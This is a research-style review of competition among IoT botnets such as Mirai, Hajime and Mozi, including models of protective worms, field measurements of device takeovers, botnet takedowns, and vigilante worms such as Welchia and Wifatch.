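Researchers modeled protective worms long before Mirai. In *Encounter-based worms*, Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy (2007) studied worms that pass between phones over short-range radio, inspired by the fight between Netsky, Bagle and Mydoom. They called the malicious worm the prey and the protective one the predator, which acts on contact without anyone's permission.

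Simulations of 1,000 phones tested three kinds of interaction between a predator worm and a prey worm. The best predator removed the prey and also patched phones that the prey hadn't reached. When the predator could only clean infected phones, at least ten times as many phones caught the prey at some point. In the third case, each worm locked the other out and neither could remove its rival, so the prey survived indefinitely on the phones it had reached first.

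Timing mattered as much in the predator-prey model as in the later ones. If all phones meet at the same rate, the predator prevents any growth of the prey only if it starts on at least as many phones as are still open to infection, so someone would have to install it on about half the phones beforehand. Bonacina and colleagues added the dormant stage and the owner's response, but their white worm cleans up more slowly because it doesn't remove the black worm until the update.

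The equations of Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy also allow for infected phones that restart and become vulnerable again, which the model of Bonacina and colleagues leaves out. *White-Hat Worm to Fight Malware and Its Evaluation by Agent-Oriented Petri Nets* (Yamaguchi, 2020) included restarts in simulations of Mirai on a grid of 25 devices. A worm modeled on Hajime cut Mirai's share by more than half, but it then occupied the devices itself. Yamaguchi therefore designed a worm that deletes itself after a set lifespan and can take over Mirai's hosts. This worm worked with any lifespan if it was good at takeovers; otherwise the result depended on how long it stayed. Percentages from only 25 devices are weak evidence about the internet, but the importance of takeovers fits the role of α in the larger models.

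Tamimi (2004) predicted that the populations of a worm and its predator would rise and fall in turn, as those of animal predators and prey do. In the model of Ventura and colleagues, such swings can occur when both strains persist, but they fade with time.

### How well the assumptions hold

Bonacina and colleagues assumed that both worms use the same flaw and that the white worm can still enter a device after the black worm has. Mirai makes that combination unlikely because it closes ports on the devices it infects. *Hey, you, keep away from my device* (2017) proposed that manufacturers spread a "white" Mirai to protect their products, but warned that it couldn't get into a device whose ports were already closed. It would have to arrive first, or wait for a restart and infect the device before Mirai did so again. A white worm with a second way in avoids this problem, but it no longer has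 the same host pool or infection rate as its rival.

The permanent patch is the most doubtful assumption for IoT devices. Many have no update to install, and a block held in memory disappears when the device restarts. Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge that updates may leave flaws open and that a reboot might remove both worms and leave the device unprotected. Protected devices would then become vulnerable again, as in the model with A and B. A white worm that had deleted itself could not protect them again, and one that stayed would have to keep competing for hosts indefinitely. New devices pose the same problem because they arrive unprotected after the worm has gone.

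Random mixing is a reasonable approximation for Mirai because Mirai picks addresses at random, so almost any host can probe any other exposed device, whatever the physical layout of the network. The prediction of a leftover botnet in the power-law network is therefore weaker for Mirai than for worms that spread between neighboring devices. In practice, mixing isn't perfectly random, because home routers hide many devices and some providers block the ports that worms use.

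To keep the equations manageable, the network models also treat each host's infection as independent of its neighbors' infections. Lee and colleagues point out that this approximation overestimates the spread of a single virus and underestimates the spread of several at once. The equations could therefore be wrong about whether a botnet close to the survival threshold will persist or die out.

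## How much botnets fought over devices in practice

The evidence for how often one botnet took a device from another comes from field measurements, beginning with the first months of Mirai. This frequency can't be determined from Mirai's code or the models.

### How Mirai split into competing botnets

Antonakakis and colleagues counted 834 devices scanning within the first minute of the Mirai outbreak, 11,000 infections within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. The total levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 hosts in September 2016, peaked at 600,000 in late November, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

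These totals combine every botnet that used Mirai's scanner. To separate the botnets, the researchers extracted the names of command servers from 1,028 Mirai samples and grouped names that had shared an internet address. This gave 33 groups with no servers in common. An infected host has to look up its command server's name before it can connect, so they counted these lookups at a large US internet provider to roughly estimate each group's size.

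The original botnet, which had attacked Krebs on Security, dominated the lookups in late September and early October. By mid-October two newer groups had overtaken it, and one of them attacked Dyn a few days later. A group's growth did not depend on new features. The group that attacked Dyn had the most lookups, although its samples showed no sign of development. Another group, which kept adding passwords, ranked 19th out of 33.

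Operators also attacked each other's servers. A program that posed as an infected host recorded attack orders from 484 command-server addresses, and Mirai attacks targeted 47 of those addresses. The servers fell into 93 groups based on the orders they sent, and Mirai botnets attacked 26 of those groups at least once.

That is good evidence of hostility between operators, but it doesn't show that devices passed from one botnet to another. The newer groups may have grown by taking the original botnet's hosts or by infecting devices it had never reached. Much of the November peak came from new devices. Variants had begun to exploit the router flaw behind the Deutsche Telekom outage, and European providers that previously had few infections suddenly had some of the most. There may also have been fewer than 33 rivals, because many groups attacked the same victims, which suggested to the researchers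 that some had the same operator.

### Timing each infection

Griffioen and Doerr followed individual hosts. In early 2018 they ran 7,500 honeypots for six weeks in home, business and cloud networks, along with a network telescope of about 65,000 unused addresses. The honeypots received 300 million login attempts, and the researchers identified 203,920 hosts with Mirai's fingerprint.

They recognised each variant by a command that Mirai sends along with its password guesses. The command is to run a program called MIRAI, which doesn't exist. If the password was right, the device replies that it can't find the program, which confirms to the scanner that the login worked. People who made variants usually replaced MIRAI with another name, such as MIORI or JOSHO, so an infected device's login attempts showed which variant it was running.

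To find out when each infection began, Griffioen and Doerr exploited a weakness in Mirai's random number generator. Such a generator computes a sequence of numbers from a starting value, the seed, and anyone who has the seed can compute the same sequence. Mirai makes its seed from four values: its start time in seconds, two numbers that identify running programs, and a count of clock ticks since the program started. These nominally contain 94 unpredictable bits, but only about 32 have to be guessed, because the tick count is nearly always the same, the two program numbers contribute only 15 bits between them, and the start time can't be much earlier than the first probe. A computer can find the right seed within a tenth of a second.

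Mirai uses the sequence to choose which addresses to probe. The researchers computed the sequence for each possible seed and compared it with the probes that reached their telescope. The matching seed contained the malware's start time. Two other values in the probes stay the same throughout an infection, so the researchers could link later probes to it. When the probes stopped for longer than expected, the researchers recorded the infection as over.

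The honeypots had good coverage. A large network operator compared one day of its own traffic records with the honeypot data and found only 2.9% more addresses guessing Telnet passwords. But some variants avoided parts of the honeypot network. OWARI, for example, skipped the business addresses.

### Who got a device after a restart

Griffioen and Doerr identified 39 variants. MIORI infected the most hosts over the six weeks (75,249), followed by malware that still used the name MIRAI (62,235) and by JOSHO (23,487). Only ten variants had more than 2,000 hosts.

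Devices that a botnet had infected before accounted for 88.5% of new infections. Most of these devices were reinfected with the malware they had just lost. About 175,000 devices carried only one variant throughout the study, while about 28,000, or one in seven, switched variants at least once.

A variant could take over a device without evicting a rival, since a restart also freed the device. The total of 28,000 takeovers doesn't separate these cases from those in which a variant removed a rival that was still running, so it is weak evidence of how well the eviction routines worked.

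The previous operator had a large advantage in reinfecting a restarted device. The average gap across all reinfections was 33 hours, probably raised by some very long gaps, since the standard deviation was more than four days. When the same malware returned, it took only 1.5 hours. The previous operator already had the device's password, whereas a rival had to find the device by scanning. Operators may also have noticed when a host stopped contacting the command server and reinfected it at once. Griffioen and Doerr suspected this but couldn't confirm it from outside.

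Variants also coexisted on 8.9% of the infected devices, usually because of the gap at port 2323. The researchers could rule out two separate devices behind one home router when both streams of probes stopped at the same moment, as they would if a single device restarted.

Two variants on one device weren't necessarily rivals. Griffioen observed XWIFZ and AKUMA running side by side on one host, and they also used many of the same loading servers. The two variants may have had the same operator, or two operators who cooperated.

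### Size and niches

A large botnet has more hosts scanning, so it should find a restarted device sooner. Griffioen and Doerr found that larger botnets did tend to acquire new devices faster, with a correlation of −0.501 between size and the time needed. Squaring that correlation shows that size explains about a quarter of the difference between variants, although they wrote that it could explain half.

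One of these was access to devices that other botnets couldn't enter. AKUMA had 17 pairs of usernames and passwords that no other variant used, including one for a mobile Wi-Fi router that was popular in Japan. AKUMA's hosts were concentrated in Japan. MASUTA had one such pair, the factory login of an old video recorder. After adding it, MASUTA took over 2,645 hosts in Vietnam in a single day and grew from 810 hosts to 3,455.

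A botnet keeps a niche like this only until a rival copies the password. The researchers tracked new passwords as they spread between variants and found that small botnets did most of the copying. Cult, for instance, took most of its borrowed passwords from JOSHO. MIRAI copied none, and MIORI copied a few from MIRAI. The large botnets didn't copy from the small ones, so a small botnet with a good password had some protection from its strongest competitors.

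Some malware also ran better than other malware on particular devices. In one provider's network, MASUTA infections lasted 32 minutes on average and MIORI infections 106 minutes, while Hajime infections lasted about nine times the network's average. The devices restarted at different times, so a power cut or a coordinated clean-up couldn't explain the short infections. Griffioen and Doerr concluded that the malware itself often caused the restarts. Each restart gave rivals another chance to infect the device.

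Once a variant was established in a provider's network, it usually kept the largest share of infections there. This may be because an operator who already has the passwords for a network's devices can reinfect those devices before a newcomer finds them, as the 1.5-hour reinfections suggest.

### Whether the botnets could sustain themselves

On an average day, 27,182 devices became infected and 26,757 lost their infection. Griffioen and Doerr estimated R0 at 1.0033. *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* reports that Mirai and its variants would die out if their operators stopped pushing new infections, which Griffioen considered the most surprising finding. This seems to conflict with the R0 estimate, because a worm with an R0 above 1 should sustain itself.

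They are compatible if the measured figure includes reseeding, meaning infections that operators started from their own lists. Researchers who count new infections from outside the botnets include these along with infections started by scanning hosts. At 1.0033, the botnets gained about 1,003 hosts for every 1,000 they lost. If operators supplied at least four of those 1,003, the infected hosts alone added fewer than 1,000, and the total would have fallen without reseeding.

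Operators probably supplied far more than that. The smaller variants, such as Cult and OWARI, grew in sudden jumps, whereas random scanning by thousands of hosts should produce a steady flow of new infections. The same malware also returned quickly after a restart, which fits with operators using saved passwords.

Reseeding is hard to measure exactly because Mirai's loader can infect both devices that hosts find and devices on a list supplied by the operator. Only infections from the list count as reseeding in the models. A botnet that loses its loader can't infect devices either way. Griffioen and Doerr found that almost all variants depended on central loading servers, which defenders could block, and that only two had their hosts carry out the infections. *Devils in the Clouds* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) traces the descendants of Mirai's loader.

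However, the data don't show that the botnets would die out. In any population of steady size, new infections roughly equal losses, whatever the R0. In the earlier example, botnet A has an R0 of 2, but each of its hosts causes only one new infection once A holds half the pool. The figure of 1.0033 likewise describes botnets that already held many of the vulnerable devices, so it doesn't measure how many infections one host would cause if all the others were open.

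Without reseeding, the botnets would have shrunk and left more devices open, so each remaining host could have infected more. The botnets might then have levelled off at a smaller size instead of disappearing. The ratio is also imprecise, because daily infections and losses both had standard deviations of more than 18,000, far larger than the gap between the two. Its true value could easily have been slightly below 1. The data support the claim that reseeding made the botnets larger more strongly than the claim that they needed it to survive.

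### Why Hajime and Mozi hardly competed

Four years later, Böck and colleagues found almost no competition between Hajime and Mozi. Hosts in both botnets pass instructions to one another instead of getting them from a central server, so the researchers could pose as members. From July 2022 to February 2023, they asked hosts for the addresses of other hosts and contacted each known host about once a minute. Unlike a honeypot, this method also finds hosts that aren't attacking anything.

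On an average day, fewer than 0.5% of infected addresses appeared in both botnets, and the share always stayed below 1%. Over the eight months, 16,221 addresses had infections from both within 24 hours. In many of these cases, the infections were probably on two different devices, since several customers of an internet provider can share one public address.

Böck and colleagues used the order of events to distinguish shared IP addresses from takeovers. If an address switched from one botnet to the other and back again, they assumed that two devices were sharing it, because each botnet locks the other out. If it switched only once, within six hours, they counted a possible takeover. They found 611 of these but considered that number too high, since a provider could have reassigned the address to another customer.

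The rule could also miss real takeovers. Griffioen and Doerr tracked a device that was usually reinfected by the same variant after a restart, but often by a different one. Böck and colleagues would have counted a device that alternated like this between Hajime and Mozi as two devices. But the result doesn't depend on the rule, because even if takeovers had happened at all 16,221 addresses, those would make up less than 2% of the addresses at which either botnet appeared.

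Böck and colleagues' explanation is that the botnets had separate niches. The Mirai variants of 2018 all guessed similar passwords, whereas Hajime and Mozi shared only four methods of attack. The researchers looked up a sample of infected addresses in Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, which had data on 11,444 of the Hajime addresses. Of those, 4,631 were MikroTik routers, for which only Hajime had an exploit. The evidence for Mozi is weaker because Shodan had data on only 14% of its addresses.

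Another possible explanation is that nobody was developing either botnet any more. Hajime had received no updates since 2018, and authorities had arrested Mozi's operators in June 2021. The operators of Mirai variants had copied each other's exploits and added new passwords in 2018, but no one was doing this for Hajime or Mozi.

A lack of development can't by itself explain why the two populations were separate, because both botnets were still spreading. On an average day, 44% of the host identities in Hajime and 47% of those in Mozi were new, mostly because devices had restarted and received a new identity. If the two botnets had depended on the same devices, they would have kept meeting on them even with nobody in charge. Niches therefore explain the separation better, though the lack of development may explain why it lasted.

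Earlier competition may also have separated Hajime and Mozi. In the exclusion model, the weaker botnet disappears from any pool of devices that both can reach, so years after the last update, each might survive mainly on devices the other couldn't reach. Measurements from 2022 can't show whether the two botnets had always infected different devices or had competed until one lost.

Mozi also survives restarts, which gave Hajime fewer chances to take its hosts. Other botnets may have held many of the devices with weak Telnet passwords, the largest group that both Mozi and Hajime could have infected. Böck and colleagues measured only Mozi and Hajime, so their result doesn't show that IoT botnets in general had stopped competing.

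### What a count of addresses can show

Böck and colleagues recorded 881,616 addresses for Hajime over eight months but estimated that it had only about 14,300 hosts on an average day. They calculated the daily estimate by adding up the largest number of hosts online at once in each provider's network. A device that changes its address usually stays with the same provider, so this method avoids counting it again under each new address.

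The gap between a botnet's total of past IP addresses and the number of machines its operator controls today can be even larger for an old botnet. On August 31, 2026, US and European authorities disrupted Sality, a Windows botnet active since at least 2003. Sality has been linked to 11 million IP addresses (Ahmed, 2026, *Sality Botnet Linked to 11 Million IPs Disrupted After 23 Years*), but the operation cut off only a little over 15,000 infected computers (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*).

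Takeover counts based on IP addresses can be too high or too low. If a provider moves an address from a customer with a Hajime infection to one with a Mozi infection, this looks like a takeover, although neither botnet took a device from the other. A real takeover can be missed when a router infected with Hajime restarts, gets a new address and is then infected with Mozi, because it looks as if one device was cleaned and a different one infected.

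Missed takeovers are the more serious problem because many takeovers happen just after a restart, when a router is also likely to get a new address. Griffioen and Doerr found no sign that many devices were reinfected after losing their malware. They thought the owners had most likely secured these devices, but some may have been reinfected under a new address.

Addresses are more reliable for locating a botnet than for tracking individual devices. Providers reassign addresses within their own networks, so the distribution of hosts between networks stays much the same. Only two provider networks were in the top ten for both Hajime and Mozi infections. About 93% of Mozi's hosts were in China, Russia, India and Greece, while Hajime's were spread much more widely. These differences are stronger evidence of separate populations than the low number of apparent takeovers.

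### Who got the devices after a takedown

When authorities seize a botnet's command servers, its former hosts remain vulnerable, and rivals can compete for all of them at once. This happened in August 2025, when US authorities charged the alleged operator of Rapper Bot, a botnet that carried out DDoS attacks for paying customers. Its main competitor was Aisuru, which is based on Mirai's code.

The takedown of Rapper Bot freed as many as 95,000 devices, according to Law in Action's *Overlords of the Internet*. Damian Menscher, a Google engineer quoted there, described a rush to take them over "as fast as possible" and said that Aisuru got more than a quarter of them. Roland Dobbins of the security company Netscout told Krebs on Security (2025) that the remaining botnets had divided up Rapper Bot's devices. He said that even a device that has been restarted and cleaned is generally infected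 with something else within minutes of going back online. That would be far quicker than the 33-hour average of 2018, but it is an expert's impression, not a measurement.

Aisuru grew rapidly in the following weeks. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets*, citing Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, describes Aisuru as filling the gap Rapper Bot had left. But Rapper Bot's devices can account for only a small part of Aisuru's size. A quarter of 95,000 is about 24,000 hosts, perhaps 8% of the around 300,000 that Aisuru had that autumn.

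XLab's informants said that Aisuru's operators also gained hosts by breaking into the update server of Totolink, a maker of cheap routers, in April 2025 and using it to distribute their malware. An operator who controls such a server can infect devices that a rival might not be able to enter by scanning.

In March 2026, authorities from several countries simultaneously took down the command servers of the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which had infected more than three million devices, according to *4 Major Botnets Dismantled* (Apostol, 2026). An expert quoted by SC Media expected the operators to rebuild and return under new names.

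On March 18, the day before the takedown, Nokia's Deepfield team reported a new competitor, a Mirai-based botnet on Android television boxes. It entered through the same exposed debugging service as Kimwolf, according to FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues*. It also seemed to work from a list of vulnerable devices instead of relying on its hosts to find them, which would let its operator infect devices quickly when they became free.

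Aisuru recovered only partly. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* reports about 1,559 attack orders a day in the weeks before the takedown, then none for almost four weeks. From April 15, Bitsight logged an average of 521 a day, about a third of the earlier rate. The company lost contact with Aisuru's servers during the gap, so the operators may have resumed attacks earlier than its records suggest. They were certainly trying to, since Bitsight saw 123 new command-server addresses in the week of March 24.

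Attack orders don't show how many hosts Aisuru lost or which botnets gained them. Kimwolf was still active in June and July, but it may not have been a rival. Bitsight found both botnets using the same relay server to install the same software, and thinks the same people may run them. If so, a device that passed from Aisuru to Kimwolf would have stayed under the same operators' control.

As Kimwolf split into competing botnets after the takedown, the number of devices used in DDoS attacks each day rose by at least 7 million, according to the Nokia figures. That is more than twice the 3 million devices the four botnets had infected. If both figures are roughly right, the competing botnets must have found millions of other devices as well as dividing up the old ones.

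Some operators share devices by arrangement. In November 2026, Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million television boxes. According to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026), Google concluded that the manufacturer, Videostrong, had sold the boxes with a back door and then charged criminal groups for access. Videostrong installed its customers' malware on the boxes itself, and several proxy services could resell the same home connection. Because Videostrong controlled access to the boxes, its customers could pay for it instead of fighting over it. Sharing probably also hurts a proxy service less than a DDoS operator, who wants all of a connection's bandwidth during an attack.

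## Hajime and earlier worms that claimed to protect devices

Most operators in these contests wanted to use the devices to launch attacks or to rent them out. A few people have instead released worms that they said would protect the devices. Two of these, Welchia and Wifatch, appeared before Hajime. Welchia's side effects are well documented, and Wifatch's developers publicly explained what they were doing.

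### Welchia

On August 11, 2003, a worm called Blaster began to spread through a flaw in the Windows service that lets one computer run procedures on another. Microsoft had released a patch almost four weeks earlier, but many computers still lacked it. A week after Blaster appeared, somebody released Welchia, also known as Nachi, which used the same flaw. Welchia deleted Blaster's program file, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. It could also enter through a second flaw, in Microsoft's web server. According to UC Davis' *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm*, Welchia was set to delete itself on January 1, 2004.

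A patch survives a restart, unlike the lockouts of Mirai and Hajime. But Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* warned that Welchia installed the patch improperly, so the computer might still be vulnerable. The faulty copy could also interfere with later installation of the genuine patch, and it didn't appear in the list of installed programs. Welchia also exploited the web server flaw but installed no patch for it.

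Welchia's traffic did more damage. Before attacking an address, the worm sent it a ping, a short message that checks whether a computer is there. Many infected computers sent pings at once, which flooded the internal networks of large organisations. The security company Symantec told ITWeb that the worm was cutting off critical servers and keeping IT staff from cleaning up Blaster.

The US Navy's internal network didn't have a Blaster problem, because its antivirus software recognised that worm. The Navy had been testing Microsoft's patch and was about to install it when Welchia arrived. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services on 50,000 PCs nearly stopped. A Navy official called it a sort of "inadvertent denial-of-service attack". Weaver (2003), in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, cited a report that three quarters of the network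 had become unusable, and thought this should end the case for defensive worms.

In September, the US State Department found Welchia on its unclassified network in Washington, so it quarantined the network that consular staff used to check visa applicants against criminal and terrorist records. The checks were unavailable from noon until 9 p.m., and the department issued no visas without them. CBS News' *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System* quoted an internal message that blamed a virus in the checking system itself. A spokeswoman denied this in IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus* and said the outage was purely a precaution. Welchia still caused the outage, because an organisation can't assume that an unknown worm on its network is harmless.

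Welchia probably contributed little to Blaster's decline. Blaster's activity began to fall within hours of its peak, days before Welchia appeared, and Blaster was still spreading a year later.

### Wifatch

In 2014, a security researcher noticed unfamiliar programs running on his home router. The programs had connected the router to a peer-to-peer network, in which infected hosts pass updates to one another without a central server. Symantec (2015) monitored this network for several months and called the worm Linux.Wifatch. The worm entered devices mostly through weak Telnet passwords, then shut down Telnet and tried to remove other malware. In place of the Telnet service, it left a message for owners to change their passwords and update the device's software.

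Wifatch could also set Dahua video recorders to restart every week. Symantec suggested that the worm couldn't properly defend these recorders, so its authors used the restarts to clear out any malware. Each restart would also have interrupted recording and left the same weakness in place.

The White Team, the group that wrote Wifatch, published answers to questions about it in October 2015. They gave their reasons as learning, understanding, fun and security, in that order. They said they felt bad about using other people's devices but argued that the benefits were greater. They wrote that Wifatch had saved bandwidth by removing malware that scanned for victims, and had saved energy by ending illegal mining programs, but they gave no figures for either. They also told owners not to trust them and said that owners should secure their devices.

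People distrusted Wifatch partly because it contained back doors that let its creators, the White Team, run commands on any host. Each command needed a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but any host can check. The White Team acknowledged that somebody might steal the key or find a bug that let anyone in. When they published Wifatch's source code, they held back the key and the infection code, according to SecurityWeek.

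Symantec saw no malicious use of Wifatch's network and described no outages like Welchia's. The worms may have differed because Welchia's hosts were often concentrated in one organisation's network, whereas Wifatch's were scattered across home connections. Symantec estimated that Wifatch had tens of thousands of hosts. The Christian Science Monitor's *Your Internet router is a security risk. Here's why* put the number of routers Wifatch entered over a year at more than 100,000. Both figures could be right if many of those routers were infected for only part of the year.

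### How Hajime worked

When Mirai's source code came out, Edwards and Profetis (*Hajime*, 2016) set up honeypots that imitated the devices Mirai attacked, hoping to study a live copy. On October 5, 2016, they caught a worm that broke in almost exactly as Mirai did but was more sophisticated. They called it Hajime, Japanese for "beginning", because Mirai means "future".

A configuration file built into Hajime dated from September 26, four days before Mirai's code became public. Edwards and Profetis therefore thought Hajime was unlikely to contain Mirai code. Its scanner seemed to come from Qbot, and they believed its author had copied Mirai's login commands so that defenders would confuse the two worms. Böck and colleagues describe Hajime as built on Mirai's password-guessing code, which is hard to reconcile with the September 26 date.

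Mirai's hosts take orders from a command server. Hajime's hosts find one another through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system whose users' computers jointly maintain a directory of who has which file. Updates reach them in four steps:

1. The host calculates an identifier from the day's date and the name of Hajime's configuration file.
2. It looks up this identifier in the BitTorrent directory and gets the addresses of other hosts that have the file.
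3. It downloads the file from one of them. The file lists the latest version of each part of Hajime for each type of processor.
4. It downloads and runs any newer part that matches its own processor, then offers that part to other hosts.

Hajime has no command server for the authorities to seize. Herwig and colleagues considered other ways to disrupt it, such as blocking its identifiers in BitTorrent software, flooding the directory with fake members or blocking the addresses of infected devices. They concluded that none would work without harming ordinary BitTorrent users or people who share an address with an infected device.

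As soon as Hajime infects a device, it sets firewall rules that block four ports. Devices use two of them, 23 and 5358, for Telnet, and internet providers use the other two, 7547 and 5555, to manage devices remotely.

About every ten minutes, Hajime displayed a message from its author that began "Just a white hat, securing some systems." A white hat is a hacker who looks for weaknesses to fix them. Few owners would have seen the message, because it appeared on the device's terminal, which most people never open on a router or camera. When Symantec examined Hajime in 2017, it found no attack code except the code that spreads the worm.

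### How the author used the researchers' report

The first version of Hajime had serious security flaws. Its hosts encrypted their messages, but a programming error made them all use the same key. Its files had a field that looked like a signature, but the hosts didn't check it. One type of message opened a command prompt on the host that received it. Somebody who understood the protocol might therefore have been able to take control of infected devices.

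Edwards and Profetis published the encryption mistake, along with traffic patterns that network operators could use to detect the worm. By April 2017 the author had fixed every bug in their report, and none of the detection patterns still worked. Hosts now accepted only messages signed with the author's key. The author had also begun to sign as "Hajime Author", although the researchers had invented the name Hajime and it appeared nowhere in the code.

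Symantec thought the report had given a malware author free quality testing. The resulting fixes made Hajime harder to detect, but they also helped owners by making it harder for criminals to take over devices while Hajime was running on them.

### How many devices Hajime had

Edwards and Profetis estimated Hajime's size from attacks on their honeypots. Each honeypot received about 70 to 100 attacks a day, which implied 260 to 370 billion attempts a day across all the addresses Hajime scanned. They assumed a device could make at most 2 million attempts a day, which gave 130,000 to 185,000 hosts, though this estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate.

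Herwig and colleagues counted hosts more directly, from January 26 to May 31, 2018. Every 16 minutes, they asked the BitTorrent directory for all hosts offering Hajime's configuration file. They also pretended to offer the file and recorded which hosts asked for it. They then connected to each host and collected its public key, a long number that Hajime generates whenever its main program starts. Counting the keys seen in each 20-minute period avoided the errors caused by changing or shared addresses.

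Until late March, Hajime had about 40,000 active hosts. On March 24 its author released the exploit for MikroTik routers. Hajime averaged 42,674 hosts in the last hour of that day and 71,026 an hour later. The number passed 93,000 at the start of March 26. It peaked at 95,746 in May, 31 hours after Hajime began using the flaw in fibre-optic routers. On May 31 the average was back down to 42,042.

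In April 2017, Kaspersky's *300,000 obeying devices* described Hajime as a botnet of almost 300,000 devices ready to work together. The figure comes from *Hajime, the mysterious evolving botnet*, on Kaspersky's research site Securelist. That study counted 297,499 different hosts that requested the configuration file at any point while it ran, many of which may no longer have been infected by the end.

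A total like this rises quickly even if the botnet doesn't grow. In early 2018, about 2,000 keys appeared and 2,000 disappeared every 20 minutes, which meant about 144,000 new keys a day. At that rate, a botnet of 40,000 hosts would produce 297,499 different keys in just over two days. Kaspersky's count is therefore compatible with Symantec's estimate, made that spring, that the botnet had tens of thousands of hosts at any one time.

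*Analyzing the Propagation of IoT Botnets from DNS Leakage*, an anonymous 2017 conference submission, shows the same effect early that year. When Hajime tried its router exploit on a router without the flaw, the router treated the command as a server name and tried to look it up. The failed lookup contained the attacking host's address and reached one of the internet's central name servers, where the researchers recorded it. They found about 100,000 attacking addresses on a busy day and about 3.26 million over four months.

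| Source | What it counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Profetis | Hosts, estimated from attacks on honeypots | October 2016 | 130,000–185,000 |
| *Analyzing the Propagation of IoT Botnets from DNS Leakage* | Attacking addresses in one day | January 2017 | about 100,000 |
| *Analyzing the Propagation of IoT Botnets from DNS Leakage* | All attacking addresses | December 2016 to April 2017 | about 3.26 million |
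| Securelist | All hosts that asked for the configuration file | early 2017 | 297,499 |
| Herwig and colleagues | Keys active in a 20-minute period | January to May 2018 | about 40,000, with a peak of 95,746 |
| Herwig and colleagues | All keys | January to May 2018 | about 10.5 million |

Computerworld's *Next-gen IoT botnet Hajime nearly 300K strong* (2017) also gave a much larger figure, 1.5 million. An executive at the network company Level 3 offered it as the number of devices that might be infected, so it isn't comparable with a count of active hosts.

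### Whether Hajime protected its hosts

Hajime blocked some of the ports that Mirai variants attacked, and Symantec agreed that this made a device more secure. But like Mirai's lockout, the block didn't fix the device's vulnerabilities and ended when the device restarted. Symantec compared this to the film *Groundhog Day*, because the same device could belong to Mirai one day and to Hajime after the next restart.

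The protection was usually brief. In March 2018 the median Hajime infection lasted 5.6 hours, and only 18.3% lasted longer than a day. In April, after the MikroTik exploit, the median was 6.9 hours and 23.7% lasted longer than a day. Restarts probably explain many of these short infections, but not all. Earlier research found that home routers restart more often in developing countries, yet Hajime infections were generally shorter in the United States than in India or Brazil.

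Herwig and colleagues found that on March 26, 2018, Hajime's author tried to make it survive restarts with an update that ran it again when the device started. The update was for one type of processor, which accounted for about three quarters of the hosts they measured. Böck and colleagues later wrote that Hajime had no way to survive a restart. Hajime's author may have withdrawn the feature, or Böck and colleagues may have relied on descriptions of older versions. The measured lifetimes can't show which account is right, because Hajime generates a new key whenever it starts, so a host that survived a restart would look like a new infection. If the feature worked, it would have restored the lockout after a restart without fixing the flaw.

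Hajime could also hinder real repairs. Radware's *Hajime* found that the worm tried to delete the firewall rules that let internet providers manage their customers' routers. Because the worm also blocked port 7547, a provider could lose control of the router. A provider that relied on that port to send updates couldn't have repaired an infected router automatically the way Deutsche Telekom did after the Mirai attack.

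The author could also open a command prompt on any host and send new code to all of them. Most hosts checked for updates at midnight UTC, so a new version of the main program reached nearly the whole botnet within about a day. According to Radware, the author, or anyone who stole the key, could use this access to launch DDoS attacks, watch people through their cameras, or brick every infected device in a chosen city. Device owners therefore depended on an anonymous person's intentions and ability to protect one key.

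Radware's researcher also asked why a white hat would keep searching for new devices and never release the old ones. The Level 3 executive told Computerworld that he had seen protective worms that patched a device and then erased themselves. But where no patch exists, a worm that erases itself leaves the device open to the next botnet. Hajime had to stay on a device to keep its ports closed, and infected devices had to keep scanning to recover those that had restarted. New exploits also let Hajime reach vulnerable devices before malicious botnets did. All of this fits both a protective purpose and preparation for a later attack.

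No one is known to have used Hajime for an attack, which is the strongest evidence for its author's claim. In 2017 a Kaspersky researcher told Computerworld that he had never seen anyone build a botnet and leave it idle, and that he expected its purpose to emerge. The author had tens of thousands of hosts and could have sold attacks, but released updates until 2018 and then apparently stopped. Hajime was still running in 2022 and 2023, on about 14,300 hosts a day.

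Given this record, the author probably meant what the message said, or at least had no interest in profit. Edwards and Profetis had also allowed that Hajime might be only a research project or a hobby. Whatever the motive, a device under Hajime's control wasn't taking part in Mirai's attacks unless another botnet was also running on it.

### Whether Hajime reduced Mirai

While Hajime was spreading, Mirai shrank from 600,000 hosts to about 100,000 in three months, according to Antonakakis and colleagues. In April 2017, Radware reported that Hajime made nearly half of the IoT botnet infection attempts on its honeypots. Herwig and colleagues recorded about 125 million failed attempts to exploit the router flaw between November 2016 and April 2018, and attributed 96.6% of them to Hajime and 3.3% to Mirai.

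These figures show that Hajime was very active, but not that it took devices from Mirai or kept Mirai from getting them. Hajime's share of attacks would also have risen if Mirai had declined for other reasons or if its operators had lost interest in the router flaw. Other causes of Mirai's decline are well documented, including repairs to Deutsche Telekom's routers and apparent action by providers such as Telefónica Colombia.

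Hajime was probably also too small to explain most of the decline. In the simple model of competing botnets, a botnet grows until the number of open hosts falls to a fixed level. Each host that both could infect and that Hajime held permanently would therefore reduce Mirai's size by one host in the long run, or by less if Mirai's operators were reseeding. Mirai lost about 500,000 hosts that winter. Even if Hajime had continuously held 100,000 devices that Mirai could also infect, this would account for only a fifth of the loss. The figure of 100,000 is a count of addresses over a whole day, so Hajime probably held far fewer devices at any moment.

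Hajime also had trouble entering devices that Mirai already held, because Mirai closed the Telnet port that Hajime needed. Radware and Symantec describe how Hajime locks out rivals but mention no routine for evicting them. Hajime's main chance would have come after a restart, when both worms could compete for the open device. Unusually long Hajime infections in one provider's network in 2018 suggest that it may have kept Mirai variants off some devices for a long time. But many of the devices Hajime gained that year were MikroTik routers, which a Mirai variant that only guessed Telnet passwords might never have infected.

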